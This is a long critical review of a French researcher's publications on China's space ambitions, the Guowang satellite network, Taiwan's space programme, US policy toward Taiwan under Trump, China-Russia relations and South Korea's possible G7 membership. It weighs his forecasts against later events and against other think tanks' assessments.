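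China and the United States are also competing for partners. By March 2026, Russia and 17 other countries had joined China's planned lunar station, while 59 countries had signed the US-led Artemis Accords, according to Business Standard. This fits Julienne's argument in *China in International Space Cooperation*, a 2024 book chapter, that China was turning to the Global South as the West closed off cooperation. He thought these new partners could not replace the established space powers, that Russia was too weak to help much, and that China might soon have to rely on itself.

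Funaiole and colleagues (2026), at the Washington think tank CSIS, see more value in the same partnerships. They argue that China is using its space industry to make developing countries dependent on it and so gain lasting influence. This is compatible with Julienne's view that the partners mostly cannot supply what China has lost, because the CSIS researchers are considering what China gains from supplying them.

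The best test of Julienne's space work is Guowang ("national network"), China's planned competitor to Starlink, the US satellite internet service run by SpaceX. The government created a state company, China SatNet, to build it in April 2021, and China asked the UN's telecommunications agency for room for 12,992 satellites in low orbit. In Ifri's *China in the Race to Low Earth Orbit*, published in April 2023, Julienne expected difficulties with finance, the lack of a proven business model, and rivalry with the United States.

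Progress on Guowang has been slow. MERICS (2026) counted 154 of its satellites in low orbit in January 2026, plus 24 for testing, just over 1% of the plan. China would have to launch about 2,600 a year to finish by the end of 2030, the target date in MERICS's *Orbital geopolitics*. SpaceX had more than 6,000 satellites in orbit by the summer of 2024.

Finance now looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2023. Caixin Global's *China Satellite Investment Soars as SpaceX Sparks Race* (2026) reports that money has poured into Chinese commercial space companies. The business model is also less speculative, since Starlink brought in at least half of SpaceX's estimated $15–16 billion of revenue in 2025, according to the article. That doesn't show that Starlink is profitable, however, and Guowang still has to find its own customers. Beijing may not insist on a profit, because it also has a military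 reason to fund low-orbit networks. MERICS notes that Starlink's usefulness to Ukraine has led the PLA to study them closely.

### Taiwan's smaller programme

Julienne did more fieldwork for *Taiwan's Rising Space Program* (2024), which draws on three trips to the island and interviews with officials, among them Audrey Tang, then digital affairs minister. Taiwan wants a space industry that could take over from semiconductors as a source of growth, and satellite links in case it loses the 14 undersea cables that carry its internet traffic. The programme is deliberately civilian, partly to avoid provoking Beijing.

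Julienne warns of what he calls the "TSMC syndrome", after Taiwan's dominant chipmaker. Many Taiwanese entrepreneurs hope to supply the one component that every satellite builder needs. But TSMC's success did not make Taiwan a smartphone giant or a world leader in AI, and selling parts would not by itself make it an independent space power. TSMC also pays well enough to lure away the aerospace engineers the new industry needs.

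He is blunter about Starlink and rules it out for Taiwan. Elon Musk, its owner, has a large Tesla factory in Shanghai, has suggested that Taiwan become a special administrative zone of China, and restricted Starlink's signal during a Ukrainian operation in the Black Sea. These are strong reasons not to rely on Starlink alone, but weaker reasons not to include it in a mix of networks like the one Tang recommended.

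The alternative already in orbit was OneWeb, which belongs to the French company Eutelsat. Eutelsat was on Ifri's 2025 donor list, which is relevant when weighing the comparison. But Taiwan's largest telecoms operator had signed with OneWeb in November 2023, a year before the paper came out, so Julienne was describing a choice Taiwan had already made.

### Artificial intelligence

Julienne has written about AI only in passing. In the 2022 quantum study, he names it as one of the technologies in which Beijing invests heavily in the hope of a breakthrough. He also mentions a 2017 government plan to combine AI with quantum computing, but discusses only the quantum side further. The Taiwan paper mentions AI as the one industry that President Lai Ching-te ranked above aerospace, and again in the remark about TSMC.

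Julienne does not appear to have published any study of AI safety or governance, though he may have discussed the subject in interviews. His Ifri profile lists space among his research areas, but not AI. Other people at Ifri write about AI. Benjamin Pajot wrote the institute's memo on DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, and John Seaman wrote the chapter on France in the 2026 ETNC report on China as a technology power. Julienne did not contribute to that report.

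## What does Julienne say about Taiwan, Russia and Europe's choices?

Since the start of 2025, Julienne has published mainly on diplomacy, especially on what Europe and China's neighbours can still expect from the United States. Most of these texts are short and several end in recommendations, so readers can check them against events more easily than his thesis.

### Taiwan and the American president

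In *Guerre d'Ukraine* (2022), an article for Ifri's journal *Politique étrangère*, Julienne compared Taiwan with Ukraine. Both are democracies next to a much stronger authoritarian state that wants their territory, but he saw two differences that put Beijing at a disadvantage. Taiwan is hard to take because it is an island, whereas Russia was struggling to conquer flat land next door. And Vladimir Putin knew in advance that American and NATO troops would stay out of Ukraine, while Beijing had to expect to face the United States. Julienne thought the war might make China's leaders more cautious, but he also mentioned the possibility that they would attack sooner because Taiwan was getting stronger.

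The second difference depended heavily on Joe Biden, who had said in Tokyo that May he was ready to defend Taiwan militarily. Biden backtracked the next day, but Julienne still thought it clear that Washington would do everything to prevent a takeover by force.

Under Donald Trump, it is no longer clear whether the United States would intervene to defend Taiwan. In *The U.S. Policy Toward Taiwan Beyond Donald Trump*, which Ifri published on 17 February 2026, Julienne and Peter Chu, a doctoral student at Edinburgh, write that this question is more pressing now than at any time in recent decades. Trump will not say what he would do, and instead repeats Xi Jinping's alleged promise not to invade while Trump is president. Chu and Julienne call such remarks "largely unfounded". They nevertheless find no evidence that Trump means to abandon the island, because other American institutions and companies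 also shape the policy.

Government agencies are the first of these. Marco Rubio, who runs both the State Department and the National Security Council, said in October 2025 that no one was considering a trade deal in exchange for walking away from Taiwan. Also in October, a battalion of Taiwanese marines went to Guam to train with the US Marines for a month. In December Washington approved an $11.1 billion arms sale that included rocket launchers, howitzers and anti-tank missiles.

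The strategy documents are less consistent. The White House's 2025 National Security Strategy mentions Taiwan eight times, more than any earlier edition, but the Pentagon's National Defense Strategy of January 2026 does not mention it. Chu and Julienne reply that the Pentagon promises to defend the "First Island Chain", the line of islands off China's coast that includes Taiwan. That is a fair reading, but the omission should still count as a bad sign if the eight mentions count as a good one.

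Chu and Julienne consider Congress Taiwan's most reliable supporter. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 provides for supplying Taiwan with defensive arms and maintaining the American capacity to resist coercion of the island. (Chu and Julienne credit Richard Nixon with establishing relations with Beijing that year, but Jimmy Carter was president.) A law that Trump signed in December 2025 requires the State Department to regularly review its limits on official contacts with Taiwan. In February 2026 the House voted 395 to 2 to shut China out of international financial bodies if it threatened the island. That bill, and others on energy and space, had not passed both houses when the study appeared.

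The third support is the technology industry. The chipmaker TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona, but Chu and Julienne do not expect the United States to become self-reliant in chips in the medium term. Nvidia, Google and Amazon have expanded in Taiwan, which gives Washington a reason to protect the island.

All this is good evidence that arms sales and official contacts will continue, but weaker evidence of what the United States would do in a war. No law in the study obliges it to fight, and the decision would fall first to the president, the one actor whose intentions Chu and Julienne cannot establish. Companies with factories and data centres in Taiwan want calm, so they could favour concessions to Beijing as easily as a firm defence. The industrial argument will also weaken as TSMC makes more chips in Arizona.

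Other specialists are less reassured. According to a March commentary in the Taipei Times (2026), Trump had suffered no appreciable political damage at home from taking a softer line on China. If so, the counterweights have not restrained him much. In *Adapting US Taiwan policy for a new strategic reality*, Hass and Blanchette (2026) drew on workshops that the American think tanks Brookings and RAND held with veterans of five administrations, and found that American policy had struggled to look ahead. Hass and Blanchette ask whether the existing policy, whose continuity Chu and Julienne welcome, can achieve what Washington wants.

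Charles-Emmanuel Detry's study of US–Taiwan relations for Ifri (2025) sets out two theories. In one, Trump gives up Ukraine to concentrate on China, and so keeps protecting Taiwan. In the other, more pessimistic theory, he trades Taiwan away for gains in the Western Hemisphere. Chu and Julienne accept neither in full. They think Trump's unpredictability has restored "strategic ambiguity", the old US practice of not saying whether it would fight for Taiwan.

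### The contest in the Pacific islands

Taiwan also has to keep its few remaining diplomatic allies, some of which are in the Pacific. Julienne's January 2026 brief, *China’s Strategy Toward Pacific Island countries*, identifies two Chinese aims there, to reduce Taiwan's diplomatic presence and to counter the influence of liberal democracies. Beijing was discreet at first but became more assertive from 2021. It has persuaded the Solomon Islands, Kiribati and Nauru to end diplomatic ties with Taipei, and it presses other countries to keep Taiwan out of regional meetings.

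Julienne is fairly calm about China's military activity. China is sending more warships and signing more security agreements, but distance, poor logistics and the islands' close ties with Australia limit what it can do. He worries more about policing agreements, above all with the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu, because they could enable political interference. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) also sees policing as a leading part of China's approach.

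The US Congress's advisory commission on China (USCC) puts far more weight on war than Julienne does. Its *China's Playbook in the Pacific Islands* (2025) describes the region as essential to Beijing's plans for blunting American military power and deterring intervention over Taiwan. There is some evidence for both views. In February 2025 Chinese warships sailed around Australia and held live-fire exercises in the Tasman Sea, according to CSIS's *China Courts the Pacific*, yet few of China's agreements in the region deal purely with security. The two assessments also cover different periods, since Julienne describes what China can do now and the commission describes what China wants to be able to do.

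He recommends that the EU work more closely with Australia, New Zealand and France, and use European satellites to monitor the region. The brief is part of ReConnect China, the EU-funded project that also published the advice on quantum partnerships, so its conclusion that the EU "has a role to play" is unsurprising.

### "Aligned but not allied"

Julienne's argument about Russia also goes back to the 2022 article, where he called China's neutrality over Ukraine a façade. Beijing avoided the word "invasion", blamed the United States and NATO, and issued four lists of principles and proposals but took no concrete initiative. It gave about €2.2 million in humanitarian aid, while Taiwan's government raised €27.6 million from its population.

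But he also saw good reasons for China to stay out of the war. Its trade with the EU was worth €2 billion a day, about six times its trade with Russia, and Xi faced Covid lockdowns, a slowing economy and a party congress. Russia's recognition of two breakaway Ukrainian republics was awkward for Beijing, which fears foreign support for separatists in Tibet, Xinjiang and Taiwan. China and the Soviet Union had also been adversaries for much of the Cold War and had fought each other in the late 1960s.

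Julienne's February 2025 brief, *The China-Russia Partnership and the Ukraine War*, describes China and Russia as "aligned but not allied". Both governments oppose the United States and liberal democracy, but mistrust and different priorities keep them from a formal alliance. North Korea's 2024 alliance with Russia complicated matters because it could destabilise East Asia and push America's allies there closer together.

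In the brief, Julienne writes that China has avoided the phrase "friendship without limits" since the invasion, and he treats this as a sign of distance from Russia. But in 2022 he wrote that Beijing still used it regularly, even after the war began. Both can be true only if China dropped the phrase later, in which case it was not reacting to the invasion itself.

In 2022 he warned that Russia could come to rely on China for its economy, diplomacy and technology, and "tomorrow perhaps" for military needs. That forecast has held up well. By early 2025 China was Russia's only remaining major source of imported military technology and components, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. His statement in the same article that China respected the sanctions against Russia now looks too generous. *Funding war, courting crisis*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, lists microelectronics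 among the Chinese exports that sustain the Russian war effort.

Whether such support makes China and Russia allies depends on the definition. *Alignment as a process*, an academic study of the relationship, distinguishes six types of alignment and places a "thick" strategic partnership short of an alliance. The usual test of an alliance is whether countries have promised to fight for each other. Russia has made that promise to North Korea, but not to China. MERICS describes the relationship in almost the same words as Julienne, and CEPA finds Beijing unwilling to give up its freedom of manoeuvre.

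The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *China and Russia* instead calls the two countries "allies without a treaty". Its evidence includes Moscow's efforts to fit its own Eurasian projects to China's Belt and Road Initiative. Those efforts show Russia adapting to a stronger partner, as Julienne predicted, but not that either country would go to war for the other. Wishnick challenges Julienne's view more strongly in *Russia and China's Grand Strategy*. She describes notable progress in military cooperation since 2022 and argues that Russia's experience of drone warfare has made it more valuable to China. The dependence may therefore be less one-sided than Julienne suggests.

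A mutual defence pledge or Chinese troops in Ukraine would refute Julienne's thesis. Joint planning for a war over Taiwan would seriously weaken it, even without a treaty. Russia's statements supporting China's claim to the island, which ECFR sees as a return for economic help, fall well short of joint planning.

Analysts disagree about what Europe should do. Julienne thinks it unrealistic to expect Beijing to mediate or to distance itself from Moscow. ECFR's *Great changes unseen* (2025) is blunter, arguing that Russia will keep China's support whether it wins or loses and that Europeans should not imagine they can change China's calculations. MERICS recommended in 2024 that Europe draw red lines and impose penalties. Beznosiuk (2025), in *China Is the Weak Link in Europe’s Ukraine Strategy*, complains that Europe's penalties still fall far short of its rhetoric.

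Julienne's 2022 account gives more reason to think pressure on China can work than his later conclusion does. In it, he listed the threat of Western countermeasures among the reasons for China's restraint. Even if pressure cannot separate Beijing from Moscow, it could still limit what Beijing supplies.

### Trump, China and Europe's room for manoeuvre

Much of Julienne's writing on Trump's second term is collective. For the inauguration in January 2025, nine authors at Ifri's Asia center covered nine countries and subregions in one paper. They expected Washington to be determined and sometimes brutal with its partners while increasing the pressure on China. They were right about the partners. Their prediction about China held for a few months, during a trade war. Ifri describes that trade war as more intense than the one in Trump's first term, in its summary of a September 2025 text it lists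 under Julienne's name. But by summer 2025 the two countries had agreed a truce, and by March 2026 Trump was telling Americans about his good relationship with Xi, as the Taipei Times commentary noted.

ETNC's June 2025 report on how Europe is coping with US-China rivalry has national chapters and one on the EU. It updates a 2020 edition to cover the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and Trump's return. Ifri lists it among Julienne's publications without identifying his contribution, so its conclusions can only be attributed to the network.

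In May 2025, Julienne joined a ChinaFile discussion of how Trump would change relations between the EU and China. The other participants included Una Aleksandra Bērziņa-Čerenkova, Frans-Paul van der Putten and Giulio Pugliese. The editors started from the idea that Trump was destroying Europe's trust in America while China offered stability.

Julienne's later work gives Europe little reason to accept that offer. *Emmanuel Macron in Japan and South Korea* (Julienne, 2 April 2026) cites an EU trade deficit with China of nearly €360 billion in 2025 and China's use of export controls on critical minerals as a weapon. Japan and South Korea have the same complaints, and he sees them as natural partners for Europe. He and Chu make a similar case for Taiwan, which also wants to depend less on Washington. Their main example is TSMC's $10.6 billion investment in a factory in Dresden, about a fifteenth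 of what the company has promised to invest in Arizona.

### South Korea and the G7

Julienne's most concrete proposal, in *Opening up the G7 to South Korea to Address Contemporary Global Challenges* (2025), is to admit like-minded democracies to the G7, above all South Korea. He wants to balance American dominance and to cooperate on trade rules, supply chains and AI governance. The G7 works by consensus, so an obstructive American government can stop it from acting. It also represents only about 10% of the world's population and 28% of its GDP. He also suggests a "G6+" format, in effect the members other than the United States working with partners. The Pacific brief also supports membership for Australia.

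Adding South Korea to the G7 would not solve the problems he starts from. The country has less than 1% of the world's population, so the group would be scarcely more representative, and an eighth member would make consensus harder. The G6+ idea would deal better with American obstruction because it needs no American consent, but most of these countries rely on the United States for their defence.

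South Korea certainly does, and Novotná (2025), in the same series, stresses that a role in the G7 would complement its American alliance, not replace it. She also expects the G7 to help Seoul stay on good terms with Japan. South Korea's government would probably find her version easier to accept than one in which it helps counterbalance the United States. In *The case for South Korea to join the G7*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, Edward Howell bases his argument on the country's economy, diplomacy and defence ties with NATO members.

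The Korea Foundation, South Korea's public diplomacy agency, supported the project behind the papers by Julienne and Novotná. A paper against South Korean membership would have been surprising from such a project, though the support does not make the argument wrong. After the June 2026 summit in Evian, South Korea's chief G7 negotiator, Kim (2026), cited Julienne's article in The Korea Times. Macron had invited President Lee Jae Myung to the summit, along with the leaders of Brazil and India. Bringing in more guests falls well short of the G7 membership Julienne proposed for South Korea.

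### In the press

Julienne comments mostly in French media, usually on the subjects of his longer studies. He shared several examples from 2025 on the social network Bluesky. In July, the business daily Les Echos quoted him on Taiwanese exercises that mobilised 22,000 reservists. In 2022, he had written about Taiwan's plans to reform its reserve forces. In September, he debated the thaw between Beijing and Washington on the television channel Arte, and in October he discussed the upcoming meeting between Trump and Xi on the radio station France Culture. He has also written for the French news site Atlantico on how China maintains order and channels protest, a topic close to that of his thesis.

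In June 2025 the magazine Le Point published Julienne's analysis of why China's army did not yet match America's. He said its weapons still lagged for the time being, despite breakthroughs celebrated loudly on Chinese social media. This matches the forecast in the quantum study that China would need decades to catch up with the US armed forces, although "for the time being" is more cautious.
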